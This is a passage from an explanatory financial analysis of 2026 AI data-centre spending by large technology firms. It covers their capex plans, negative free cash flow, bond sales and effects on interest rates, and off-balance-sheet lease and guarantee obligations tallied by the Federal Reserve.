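The nine firms' borrowing can't explain much of the change so far. Prices began to move together more closely after 2022, but the firms' heavy bond sales started only in late 2025, and their bonds were still a small part of bond indices.

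In April the IMF (2026) offered a different explanation, that supply shocks had become more frequent. A sudden rise in energy prices, for example, lowers share prices by reducing company profits. It also raises inflation, which tends to push up interest rates and so lower the prices of existing bonds. Supply shocks could explain why bond and share prices have moved together, but they explain less about credit spreads, which already exclude changes in government yields. The IMF considered the effect of an AI slowdown on financial stability "modest currently".

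## March to December 2026: what the firms have planned to spend since

By October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion for the year, roughly $85 billion more than they had planned in January. Platformonomics compiled the plans below as the firms reported their results, and estimated Microsoft's January figure. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range for October.

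| Capex planned for 2026 | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | about $630–660 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

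Microsoft made its $5 billion cut in October because outside suppliers delivered data centre capacity late, so the cut isn't a sign of weaker demand.

Alphabet and Meta could also finish the year below plan. Alphabet spent $132 billion in the first nine months and would need to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter. Its quarterly record, set in the third quarter, is $51.4 billion. Meta would need to spend $49 billion to $59 billion in the fourth quarter, and its quarterly record is $34.9 billion. The firms will probably move any unspent amount into 2027.

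### Why the plans rose

Alphabet said in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* that its first spending plan for 2026 would meet customer demand and let it pursue new opportunities. Its backlog, the value of contracts it had signed but not yet fulfilled, had grown 55% in three months to $240 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, its cloud revenue had doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, according to 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026). Amazon told investors that its cloud unit, AWS, could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

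Meta has no comparable cloud business and builds mainly for its own products. It called its AI system Muse "very compute-intensive to run" but expected to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

Higher prices for chips and memory can also raise a spending plan without adding any computing power. Alphabet is especially exposed because about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment. If that equipment cost 10% more, a $200 billion plan would rise by about $13 billion. Alphabet raised its plan by $20 billion between January and July, so a price increase of about 15% could explain all of it. Each firm gives its plan as a single sum, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase is extra capacity.

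Power affects capex less directly. A firm that buys electricity under a long contract records the payments as a running cost, so the contract adds to its future commitments but not to its capex. Its capex rises only if the firm itself pays for generators or grid connections.

### Oracle and the smaller spenders

Oracle's capital spending grew even faster. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Oracle expected to spend $50 billion in the fiscal year to May 2026, up from $21.2 billion the year before. It spent $55.7 billion. For fiscal 2027 it planned about $70 billion, plus $20 billion to $25 billion in early payments for components, according to The Next Web.

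The OECD's method for converting fiscal years gives Oracle about $64 billion of capex in calendar 2026, or up to $79 billion with the early payments. Even the higher figure is little more than half of what Meta plans to spend. This supports the view that the OECD's four largest spenders, which its text does not name, are the four in the table.

Oracle expected its capital spending to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and then fall, according to 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026). It also planned to add 7 gigawatts of data centre capacity over the next few years. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, building and equipping that much would cost about $290 billion, far more than Oracle would spend in two years at its fiscal 2027 rate. So other companies will probably pay for much of it, as Vantage is doing in Texas and Wisconsin.

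The OECD's estimate left about $120 billion a year for the five firms outside the top four. Oracle would spend more than half of that in 2026, leaving roughly $40 billion to $55 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Apple and IBM together.

IBM spent the smallest share of its sales on capex in 2025 of the nine firms, and Apple the second smallest, according to the OECD. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle build data centres largely to rent computing power to other companies. Apple has no such business, and IBM's is small. Apple also had the most free cash flow relative to its capex, so it has little need to borrow for the data centres it builds.

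Tencent and Alibaba ranked just above Apple. Both sell cloud computing, but in 2025 they each spent a smaller share of their sales on capex than any of the five big American builders. Alibaba still had little free cash flow relative to its capex, and only Oracle had less.

### How the plans compare with the OECD's estimate

The OECD's estimate of $3.5 trillion for the four largest spenders averages $700 billion a year, slightly less than they planned to spend in 2026. The comparison is fair only if Microsoft's $170 billion is for the calendar year rather than its fiscal year, which ends in June.

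The quarterly figures suggest that the $170 billion is not for the fiscal year to June 2027. Microsoft spent about $45 billion from July to September, judging by Platformonomics' total for the four firms. 中财网's *海外云厂商AI投入加速 云业务收入超预期* (2026) reported that Microsoft's capex should exceed $50 billion in the following quarter. If the $170 billion were for that fiscal year, Microsoft would have at most $75 billion left for the first half of 2027. Its capex would have to drop to an average of less than $38 billion a quarter, when the firm expects it to accelerate.

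If the four firms kept spending at their 2026 rate, they would spend $3.6 trillion to $3.7 trillion by 2030, a little more than the OECD's figure. But Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expected its capex to "increase significantly". 凤凰网 put Alphabet's 2027 capex at more than $300 billion. That is close to analysts' average forecast of $301 billion, which Barron's reported in August, so it may be the analysts' forecast rather than Alphabet's own plan.

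Platformonomics thought the four firms would probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. That would bring their spending for 2026 and 2027 to about $1.73 trillion, roughly half of the OECD's five-year figure of $3.5 trillion. To finish at the OECD's figure, they would have to cut their capex to about $590 billion a year from 2028 to 2030, around 40% below the 2027 level. A fall that large is possible, since North American telecom operators cut their capex by almost half between 2000 and 2002, but analysts do not expect one.

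If the firms instead held their capital spending at $1 trillion a year until 2030, they would spend about $4.7 trillion. Adding the OECD's $600 billion for the other five firms gives $5.3 trillion, close to the $5.4 trillion in the later consensus that Vanguard charted. The consensus has therefore risen by roughly a third since the OECD made its calculation, although Vanguard may not cover the same firms. Until the OECD's next report, the newer consensus is the better guide, though it is just as uncertain for the later years.

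### More than $3 trillion of commitments

By late October, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion is for future leases and $1.9 trillion is for other orders, such as equipment, buildings and energy.

Alphabet had the largest commitments, with $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of future leases and other obligations. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that some of the payments are due after 2031. Meta had commitments of more than $800 billion, slightly under half for data centre leases that had not yet started. Some of these leases last 30 years.

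Bloomberg had counted nearly $2.4 trillion in July, but that total excluded Oracle, so comparing the two counts exaggerates the growth. Alphabet's commitments were then $902 billion and Meta's nearly $700 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*. These two firms alone therefore added roughly $275 billion in three months.

Bloomberg's $3 trillion total counts commitments, so it only partly overlaps with the OECD's $4.1 trillion of capex. If Amazon orders $10 billion of chips for delivery in 2027, the order counts as a commitment now and as capex when Amazon pays for the chips. If Meta signs an ordinary 30-year lease at $1 billion a year, Bloomberg's total rises by $30 billion but capex doesn't rise. A data centre that Microsoft intends to build in 2029 but has not ordered may be in analysts' capex forecasts but is not yet a commitment.

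Some of the commitments are also unrelated to data centres, including consumer hardware at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). The count excludes existing debt and leases already in effect, and its figures for Microsoft's purchases date from June.

Alphabet's purchase commitments equal more than four years of capex at its 2026 rate, though some of the money is for energy and other running costs. If demand for AI weakened, Alphabet could drop projects it had not started, but it would still owe its suppliers under these commitments. Such commitments make a sudden collapse in spending less likely, but the firms could have to keep paying for capacity they no longer want, as some telecom operators did after 2000.

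### Where free cash flow turned negative

Oracle was the first of the large American builders to spend more on capital expenditure than its operations brought in as cash. Its free cash flow was close to zero in mid-2025 and fell to minus $23.7 billion in the fiscal year to May 2026. By the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta also had negative free cash flow, while Microsoft's was still positive.

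The position looks better over a full year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had free cash flow of $62 billion in the twelve months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion, so the other three had about $105 billion between them.

Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter, according to Kataria (2026), in *Alphabet postQ*, though 凤凰网 reported in its headline that the third quarter was the first time. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculated that capex was 121% of operating cash flow in the third quarter, which left a shortfall of $9.1 billion. Data centres were only part of the cause, because Alphabet also paid a European Commission fine and built up stocks of the AI chips it sells to other companies.

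If Alphabet carried out its capex plan and its operating cash flow stayed the same in the fourth quarter, the shortfall would grow to $21–31 billion. Alphabet seems to have prepared for this. Rijo reported that it had sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of shares, together more than four times the third-quarter shortfall. Oracle also sold $20 billion of shares. Aldasoro and colleagues doubted that the firms would rely heavily on share sales, so these have played a larger part than one might have expected.

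A bond manager at the investment firm Invesco noted in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) that every major hyperscaler except Microsoft had also issued debt during 2026.

Invesco expected the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to fall to a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and to become positive again by 2029. JPMorgan's figures imply a similar shortfall for 2027. If Invesco is right, the firms' need to borrow could start to fall in 2028. The OECD's average of $238 billion of bond sales a year would then be too low for the next year or so and perhaps too high for the end of the decade. Invesco's forecast assumes that capex growth will slow while operating cash flow keeps rising, and analysts have repeatedly predicted such a slowdown too early.

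Oracle forecast positive free cash flow in the second half of fiscal 2028 and more than $30 billion in fiscal 2029, according to Reuters' *Oracle expects to turn cash flow positive* (2026). Analysts had generally expected its free cash flow to still be negative in fiscal 2029. Oracle also promised to raise no more than $20 billion in new money through fiscal 2030, half from debt and half from shares, not counting refinancing of existing debt. It can probably keep that promise only if its capital spending falls on schedule, and in fiscal 2026 that spending was $5.7 billion more than planned.

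## March to December 2026: bond sales and their effect on interest rates

Four of the OECD's nine firms sold about $229 billion of bonds between January and late November 2026, nearly twice what all nine sold in 2025. The amounts below are from Brill, the Invesco bond manager. The last column shows each amount as a share of the firm's planned capex for 2026, using the midpoint where a firm gave a range and the $64 billion estimate for Oracle's calendar year.

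| Firm | Bonds in dollars | Bonds in other currencies | Total | Share of planned capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $63 billion | about $36 billion | $99 billion | 45% |
| Alphabet | $45 billion | about $35 billion | $80 billion | 40% |
| Meta | $25 billion | none listed | $25 billion | 18% |
| Oracle | $25 billion | none listed | $25 billion | 39% |
| Microsoft | none | none | none | 0% |

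Microsoft still had positive free cash flow and did not need new debt. Meta's figure is low partly because a separate vehicle sold the bonds for its El Paso data centre, as one did for Hyperion.

Amazon raised about half of its borrowing for the year in a record bond sale in March. In September it sold sterling bonds for the first time, raising $5.76 billion, according to *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first-ever sterling bond sale* (Sunil, 2026). *Amazon raises £4.25bn in sterling bond debut* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the bonds fall due after 3, 6, 12 and 19 years and yield between about 5.2% and 6.7%.

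Investors ordered £10.65 billion of the sterling bonds, 2.5 times the amount on sale. Orders for Meta's $30 billion bond sale in October 2025 were more than four times the amount on sale. The lower ratio for the sterling bonds is weak evidence that investors were tiring of such bonds, because the sterling market is much smaller than the dollar market.

Nearly a third of the $229 billion was in currencies other than the dollar. Borrowing abroad lets a firm reach pension funds and insurers that want bonds in their own currency, and rely less on American investors who already hold a lot of its debt. With a month to go, the four firms had sold $158 billion in dollars and $71 billion in other currencies. JPMorgan's June forecast was $150 billion in the United States and $100 billion elsewhere.

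*AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports that credit strategists complained the firms gave too little warning of their bond sales. An investor who doesn't know that Amazon is about to sell $50 billion of bonds can't set aside cash for them, and may have to sell other bonds in a hurry to buy them.

### Why the published totals differ so much

Published totals for 2026 range from $132 billion to more than $800 billion, and the lower ones cover only the big technology firms. Vanguard's data, published in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*, cover the same five firms as Brill's but stop in July. The Bank of England's forecast, reported in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), adds a sixth firm, which Faisal identifies as SpaceX in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026).

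The higher totals also include other borrowers, such as data centre developers, and other kinds of debt. They come from 智通财经's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026), AFP's *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) in The Straits Times, and a market estimate in EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The Federal Reserve published its own count in November, which Lichtenberg (2026) described in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. The largest figure is from EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026), an article on a speech by the Fed's vice chair for supervision.

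| Estimate | Amount | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | $132 billion | To 31 July | Bonds of five American hyperscalers | 11% of US investment-grade supply |
| Brill | $229 billion | To late November | Debt of the same five firms | Not given |
| Bank of England | Over $305 billion | Whole year (forecast) | AI-related bonds of six hyperscalers | About 8% of global investment-grade issuance |
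| 智通财经 | Nearly $368 billion | To late October | Bonds of hyperscalers and data centre developers | Not given |
| AFP | About $500 billion | To September | Borrowing by the technology sector | Not given |
| EconoTimes | $599 billion | 2026 | AI-related debt | Not given |
| Federal Reserve | Over $680 billion | To October | Debt tied to advanced computing | About 31% of non-financial investment-grade issuance |
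| EconoTimes | Over $800 billion | Whole year (forecast) | AI-linked borrowing | Not given |

The Bank of England's 8% and the Fed's 31% are shares of different markets. The 8% is a share of global issuance, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). If $305 billion is 8% of that issuance, the total is about $3.8 trillion, which must include bonds from banks. The Fed left out banks and other financial companies, and it counted many more AI borrowers. The $305 billion would be about 12% of the roughly $2.6 trillion a year of non-financial bonds in the OECD's comparison.

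The Fed's 31% covers only investment-grade debt, while the $680 billion includes some debt rated below investment grade, so dividing the $680 billion by the size of the market does not produce the Fed's figure. The share that the Fed puts at 31% was less than 6% in 2023.

"US investment-grade issuance" has more than one definition. If the hyperscalers' $132 billion is 11% of it, companies sold about $1.2 trillion by the end of July. *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd* (Ma, 2026) reports that the strategist Ed Yardeni put the total for the same months at $1.7 trillion, which would make the hyperscalers' share 8%.

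EconoTimes noted that the Fed's count includes private sales under Rule 144A, which lets large institutions trade bonds among themselves without public registration. The count excludes placements under Section 4(a)(2), another exemption for private sales, so it misses some private debt.

The $800 billion forecast is consistent with the Fed's count of $680 billion in ten months, a pace of about $816 billion a year. It is different from the figure given by Fed governor Michael Barr, who expected the debt on the balance sheets of seven large AI firms to exceed $800 billion by the end of the year. Barr's figure is their total debt, including debt from earlier years, and two of the seven firms are the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom.

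### How the sales compare with the OECD's scenarios

The OECD projected average bond sales of $238 billion a year from 2026 to 2030 in its base case and $410 billion in its high case. Brill's $229 billion is the most comparable figure because it counts what firms on the OECD's list borrowed in their own names. It leaves out December, as well as borrowing by Apple, IBM, Alibaba and Tencent.

The OECD's nine firms sold $122 billion of bonds in 2025. Vanguard put the five American hyperscalers' sales that year at $93 billion, while IESE Business School gave $109 billion for the big American technology firms, so the other four firms sold perhaps $13 billion to $29 billion. If they sold as much in 2026, adding their sales would bring the nine firms' total to late November to about $240 billion to $260 billion, slightly above the base case and far below the high case.

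The Bank of England's forecast of $305 billion is 28% above the base case, but it covers the whole year and includes SpaceX, which isn't on the OECD's list. EconoTimes quoted a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for the five American firms, so the true figure for them may be higher than Brill's.

Bond sales reached the five-year average in the first year, sooner than the OECD's method implied. In early 2026, analysts forecast spending of $540 billion to $667 billion, and applying the OECD's 29% to that range gives only $157 billion to $193 billion of bonds.

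The OECD's 29% ratio of bond sales to capex matched the combined ratio for the five American firms. They planned about $794 billion of capex for 2026, and their $229 billion of bond sales equalled 29% of that. Bond sales exceeded the forecast because capex did. The match is partly luck, since no single firm's ratio was close to 29%. The combined ratio had also risen, from about 23% over 2020 to 2025 on Vanguard's figures.

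The five firms' bond sales could reach the high case of $410 billion in 2027. Analysts expected the firms to spend $1.08 trillion that year, so bonds would have to cover 38% of spending. Bonds covered a larger share at both Amazon and Alphabet in 2026. The Bank of England expected the financing needs of AI businesses to grow further in 2027, and Goldman Sachs expected technology companies to borrow $1.2 trillion, according to AFP.

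### How company borrowing could raise government yields

Economists say government borrowing "crowds out" companies when it leaves them less money to borrow or makes borrowing more expensive. In 2026 several investors argued that the reverse was happening, with AI companies driving up what the US government had to pay to borrow.

Suppose savers have $100 billion to put into bonds this year. The government wants to borrow $80 billion and companies want $20 billion. If companies decide to borrow $40 billion instead, borrowers want $20 billion more than savers have. Yields have to rise until savers move more money into bonds or some borrowers cut back. The government can't easily cut back, because it has a deficit to cover. AI companies may not cut back either if they expect very high returns. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said much of their borrowing was almost unaffected by yields: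 "They don't really care what they're paying".

If investors regard Amazon's bonds as nearly as safe as the government's, they will switch to whichever pays slightly more. Extra company bonds then raise both company and government yields, and the credit spread between them hardly changes. Without this switching, the extra bonds might raise company yields more than government yields and widen the spread.

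Yardeni argued in August that corporate bond sales had raised Treasury yields rather than corporate spreads. Companies had sold 27% more investment-grade bonds than a year earlier, yet spreads had barely widened. He also pointed out that private investors abroad had bought more American corporate bonds than Treasury bonds over the previous year. By early October the ten-year Treasury yield was above 5.3%, the highest since 2002.

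Stable spreads don't prove his case, though, because anything that raises all yields together, such as higher expected inflation or a larger government deficit, would leave spreads unchanged. Brill thought high total yields were attracting investors who care more about income than about the spread. If so, high Treasury yields helped keep spreads narrow.

The foreign purchases are better evidence because they show where some of the money went, though not why it went there. A foreign investor might prefer Alphabet's bonds because Alphabet is selling a lot of them, or because the US government's finances look worse than they did.

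Microsoft sold no bonds in 2026, and anyone who bought its existing bonds paid the previous owner, who could then buy a Treasury bond. The company therefore doesn't illustrate the argument, although it is a popular example. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert Financial, told AFP that an investor might buy Microsoft's bonds instead of a Treasury bond.

### How large the effect could be

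The hyperscalers borrow much less than the US government. Their debts grew by $365 billion between the end of 2024 and late 2026, according to Brill, while the government was heading for a deficit of about $2 trillion in a single year. But the deficit was already very large before AI borrowing rose sharply. Yields are more likely to change when borrowing changes, so the growth in each kind of borrowing matters more than its size.

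智通财经 reported that hyperscalers and data centre developers accounted for about a third of the year's increase in bond sales worldwide, twice as much as governments. The article also ranked Amazon as the world's fourth-largest bond issuer, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy.

These comparisons are misleading because the count seems to leave out most government bonds. It puts worldwide sales by all borrowers at $6.61 trillion by late October, but the OECD expected its member governments alone to sell $18 trillion of bonds in 2026. The count probably omits most government bonds because it mainly covers bonds sold through banks, and governments sell most of theirs at auctions. The article is good evidence that Amazon became the largest corporate issuer, but not that AI companies added more to the world's bond supply than governments did.

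The Bank of England, more cautious than Yardeni, said the scale of AI financing might be contributing to upward pressure on global real interest rates (rates minus expected inflation). Higher inflation alone doesn't raise real rates, so this claim is more useful than one about ordinary yields. But government deficits can raise real rates, so the Bank's statement leaves open how much of the pressure came from AI.

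### Other reasons yields rose

Inflation was an obvious cause of the higher yields. The war against Iran raised energy prices, and investors who expect prices to rise want a higher yield to compensate. Strong American economic growth also added to inflation.

Tensions in the Middle East also affected bonds through the term premium, the extra yield investors want for holding one long bond instead of buying a series of short ones. Orrick, writing about the Fed's May report, noted that Treasury term premiums had risen partly because of these tensions. The premium tends to rise when investors are less sure about future inflation and interest rates.

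Central banks responded by tightening policy. The Bank of England raised its interest rate in October, and market prices implied an 80% chance of another rise in December, according to 中财网. Expectations of higher central bank rates raise bond yields because investors can keep their money in short-term deposits instead of buying bonds.

Hedge funds may also have affected interest rates. They held 7% of all US government bonds at the end of 2025, AFP reported, but their share had fallen by October 2026, so other investors had to hold more. A sell-off in French government bonds also unsettled credit markets in the autumn.

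These causes are hard to separate from AI. Data centre construction raises demand for workers, electricity and equipment, which can add to inflation and lead central banks to raise rates. Johanna Chua, an economist at Citigroup, said central banks were coming to see the AI investment cycle as a lasting source of upward pressure on the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows an economy.

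Chris Della Fave, of the fund-raising advisory firm Post Oak Group, thought AI debt would probably keep yields from falling much even if the war and the oil market settled down. A fall in energy prices would test this fairly well. If real yields stayed high, inflation would be a weaker explanation, though deficits would remain a strong one. On the evidence from 2026, AI borrowing probably raised government yields somewhat, but nobody has shown by how much, and deficits and inflation could account for most of the rise.

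### What strong borrowers paid

Investment-grade spreads averaged just under 80 basis points at the end of November, according to Brill. The Fed's November report found that they had changed little since the spring, although Treasury yields had risen markedly and spreads on lower-rated bonds had widened slightly (summarised in 第一财经, *美联储重磅报告*, 2026).

Companies still paid much more to borrow. At a spread of 78 basis points over a Treasury yield of 5.3%, a company pays about 6.1%. Replacing $1 billion of older bonds that pay 4% or less would add at least $21 million a year to its interest costs. The OECD was right to expect refinancing to become more expensive, but the narrow spreads that worried it had not widened much by late 2026.

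There are good reasons for spreads on the large technology firms' bonds to stay fairly low. Early in the year, Fed staff judged that most technology firms had low enough debts to borrow more, according to minutes quoted by Fortune (2026). Brill calculated that since the end of 2024 the hyperscalers' debts had grown by $365 billion and their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation by $323 billion. That is about $1.13 of new debt for each extra dollar of yearly earnings, while the average American investment-grade company owes nearly $3 for each dollar it earns in a year.

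But the market average can hide changes at individual firms. In July S&P Global warned that hyperscalers were paying a higher premium over risk-free bonds, according to Ma. The cost of insuring Meta's and Oracle's debt against default also rose significantly. Oracle's spreads widened as investors began to question how much money it needed. It had $125 billion of debt and shrinking cash reserves, and it faced a possible delay to a large data centre project in New Mexico.

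AFP reported that even Meta had to offer more than 7% interest on bonds in 2026. A year earlier, it had paid 5.75% on a forty-year bond. The 7% is a poor measure of how far investors' trust in Meta fell, because much of the difference must come from higher Treasury yields and AFP did not specify whether Meta itself or one of its data centre vehicles had sold the bonds.

The OECD's concern that bonds and shares might fall together was tested in November, when companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week before prices partly recovered. The Bank of England found that hedge funds made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing, but that the fall had little effect on other markets. Brill's figure for spreads, which dates from after the fall, suggests that investors did not start treating investment-grade bonds like technology shares, though they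 could in a longer slump.

Financial firms were more worried than the spreads imply. In September and October the Fed asked 23 contacts at banks, brokers, funds and advisory firms about risks to the financial system, and 87% named AI, up from 50% in the spring survey.

### What weaker borrowers paid, and whether smaller ones were pushed out

Data centre developers paid far higher interest rates than the hyperscalers. Some offered up to 7.2% on investment-grade bonds in the United States and up to 10% on lower-rated ones, according to 智通财经. Those top rates are roughly 190 and 470 basis points above a ten-year Treasury yield of 5.3%, and the investment-grade spread is more than twice the average. The exact spreads depend on when the bonds fall due.

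Investors sold CoreWeave's low-rated bonds heavily in early October because of its growing debts, and the sell-off unsettled the wider credit market. Lenders also tightened their terms. Brill found them asking for faster repayment, stronger leases, more collateral, and finished buildings instead of construction sites. His firm was holding back cash because it expected AI bonds to become cheaper, even though he thought the market had absorbed the supply so far.

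The hyperscalers did not push other large companies out of the bond market. On Yardeni's figures, American investment-grade bond sales were about $360 billion higher in the first seven months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and the five hyperscalers sold $132 billion of bonds in the 2026 period. Even if they had sold none in the 2025 period, other companies' sales would have grown by about 17%. Financial companies' share of bond sales fell to its lowest in at least ten years, but they did not necessarily borrow less, because the market had grown so much.

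Small companies borrow mostly from banks and private credit funds, so bond sales provide little information about them. The Federal Reserve (2026) found in May that some lower-rated and riskier private firms were less able to pay their interest, especially those with floating-rate loans. The interest on such loans follows short-term rates, so these firms suffer more from central bank policy than from competition with Amazon for bond buyers.

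Small companies' lenders may also have less money to offer. 第一财经 reported that investors were withdrawing money from business development companies, funds that lend mainly to small and medium-sized firms, and that the funds were limiting withdrawals. The Bank of England found that weaker borrowers faced higher refinancing costs. Neither finding shows that lenders turned small companies away to buy hyperscalers' debt.

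## Autumn 2026: obligations that do not appear as debt

By late 2026, the large technology firms had taken on obligations beyond bonds and loans. They had leased data centres that were still under construction, placed orders for years ahead and guaranteed other companies' payments. On 13 November, the Federal Reserve published a count of these obligations in the "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout" section of its Financial Stability Report. According to Lichtenberg, none of the five previous editions had such a section.

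The Fed studied Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia and Broadcom. The first five are also among the OECD's nine firms. Nvidia and Broadcom design chips for data centres, so the Fed's group includes sellers of AI equipment as well as buyers. It leaves out the OECD's other four firms, Apple, IBM, Alibaba and Tencent.

By mid-2026 the seven firms had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun, and had more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Together these obligations exceed $3 trillion, nearly four times the firms' recorded debt of about $800 billion. Fed governor Michael Barr said the obligations had grown faster than the debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

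EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the debt had passed $800 billion by the end of June, sooner than Barr's year-end forecast implied, but the difference hardly affects the comparison.

### What the firms have promised

A firm that leases an unfinished data centre normally owes no rent until the building is ready. Under American accounting rules, it records a liability only when the lease begins. Much of the $1 trillion will therefore appear on the firms' balance sheets over the next few years, as developers finish the buildings.

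A take-or-pay contract obliges the buyer to pay for an agreed quantity whether or not it uses it. Suppose a firm agrees to pay $200 million a year for electricity for ten years, then needs only half of it. The firm still pays the full $200 million a year. If it can resell the unused half for $60 million, it loses $40 million a year on a contract with a face value of $2 billion. Suppliers want these contracts because they have to build a power plant or a production line before they can deliver anything, and a signed contract helps them borrow the money.

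A residual value guarantee, like the one Meta gave for Hyperion, costs the firm money only if the asset is later worth less than an agreed sum.

The Fed combined contracts and guarantees in one figure, which makes the guarantees look more important than they are. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the seven firms' filings and got $3.18 trillion.

| Kind of obligation | Seven firms' total | Largest amount at one firm |
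|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707 billion |
| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion | Alphabet, $51 billion |

On these figures, guarantees for other companies make up about 4% of the total. The rest is for things the firms intend to use or sell themselves. Nvidia has $279 billion of contracts for supplies and manufacturing capacity, most of which it presumably needs to make chips to sell. The Fed did not explain exactly which contracts it included, so the split by Cape Fear Advisors is approximate, but Cape Fear's total is close to the Fed's.

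The guarantees are growing quickly, though. In August Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for a data centre campus that the developer SB Energy is building in Ohio. That deal nearly doubled the seven firms' guarantees, to $220 billion, or about 7% of the total. The Fed's chart may not include it, because Nvidia signed it seven weeks after the chart's latest figures.

### Why the total cannot be compared with debt

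Barr called the $3 trillion a "potential maximum nominal value". It is nominal because a dollar of rent due in 2045 counts as much as a dollar due next month, and maximum because each guarantee counts in full, however unlikely the firm is to pay it. The Fed warned that the figures are "not directly comparable" with debt.

A hypothetical firm shows how much difference this makes. It owes $10 billion in bonds and has made the three promises below. The last column uses a 6% interest rate, at which a dollar due in a year is worth about 94 cents today.

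| Promise | Face value | Rough value today |
|---|---|---|
| Rent of $1 billion a year for 15 years, starting in three years | $15 billion | $8.6 billion |
| Take-or-pay contract for $1 billion a year for five years, starting in one year | $5 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Guarantee of up to $10 billion, with a 10% chance of having to pay $4 billion | $10 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Total | $30 billion | $13.2 billion |

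The commitments are three times as large as the firm's bonds by the Fed's method, but only about 1.3 times as large at present value.

The $10 billion bond figure also excludes future interest, whereas the $15 billion rent figure includes every payment. If the bonds pay 6% a year for 15 years, the firm will owe $9 billion in interest, and the bond total comparable to the rent would be $19 billion.

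The firm also gets data centres in return for most of this money, and it loses only if they turn out to be worth less than the rent. But a firm that has to pay on a guarantee may get little or nothing back.

Some of the maximum amounts include payments that cannot all fall due. Meta's maximum for Hyperion, for example, includes both rent and a guarantee, but Meta would owe nothing under the guarantee if it stayed and paid rent until the bonds matured.

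The expected cost is also a poor guide to the danger, because one event could trigger many guarantees at once. If ten firms each gave the guarantee in the table, their combined expected cost would be $4 billion. In an AI slump, all ten might have to pay, for a total of $40 billion. The maximum is therefore a useful measure of how far losses could spread, but it is not a forecast.

### How a developer's loan can reach insurers and banks

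The Fed was concerned that these promises connect strong companies to weak ones. A large firm's good credit can support a riskier project "without having an immediate, direct effect" on the firm's balance sheet.

A developer might finance a $10 billion data centre with $1.5 billion of its own money, $6.5 billion in bank loans and $2 billion in loans from investors, who charge a higher interest rate because they are repaid only after the banks. The lenders agree because a large technology firm has signed a 15-year lease. The technology firm plans to sell the computing power to an AI start-up.

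If the start-up fails, the technology firm still owes the rent, so the developer can repay its lenders. The firm bears the loss unless it finds another customer. An investor who looked only at the firm's recorded debt before the lease began would not have seen this risk.

If the technology firm cannot pay either, the developer may have to sell the building. If it sells for $6 billion, the banks get all of it and still lose $0.5 billion. The investors who are repaid after the banks lose their whole $2 billion, and the developer loses its $1.5 billion.

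The investors in this riskier debt include life insurers, business development companies and other private credit funds, according to the Fed. High-yield bond funds, which buy bonds rated below investment grade, also hold some of it. Many of these investors manage ordinary people's savings, so those savers could bear some of the losses.

Oracle's project with Vantage in Texas and Wisconsin, where OpenAI will use the computers, has much the same structure. The lenders depend first on Oracle, whose finances are weaker than Microsoft's or Alphabet's. Oracle's ability to pay depends partly on OpenAI.

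### How much the banks have at stake

A bank in this example could lose more than its share of the $0.5 billion. It may also have lent to the private credit funds that hold the riskier debt, to the technology firm, or to a utility that built a power plant for the site.

The Fed found that the largest American banks' total exposure to all these kinds of borrower, and to the separate vehicles that own AI assets, was close to $1 trillion. Expected losses are much smaller, because many of the borrowers have other sources of income and some loans are much safer than others. A loan to Microsoft, for instance, is much safer than a loan to a developer with a single tenant. A loss of 5% of the total, for example, would cost the banks about $50 billion.

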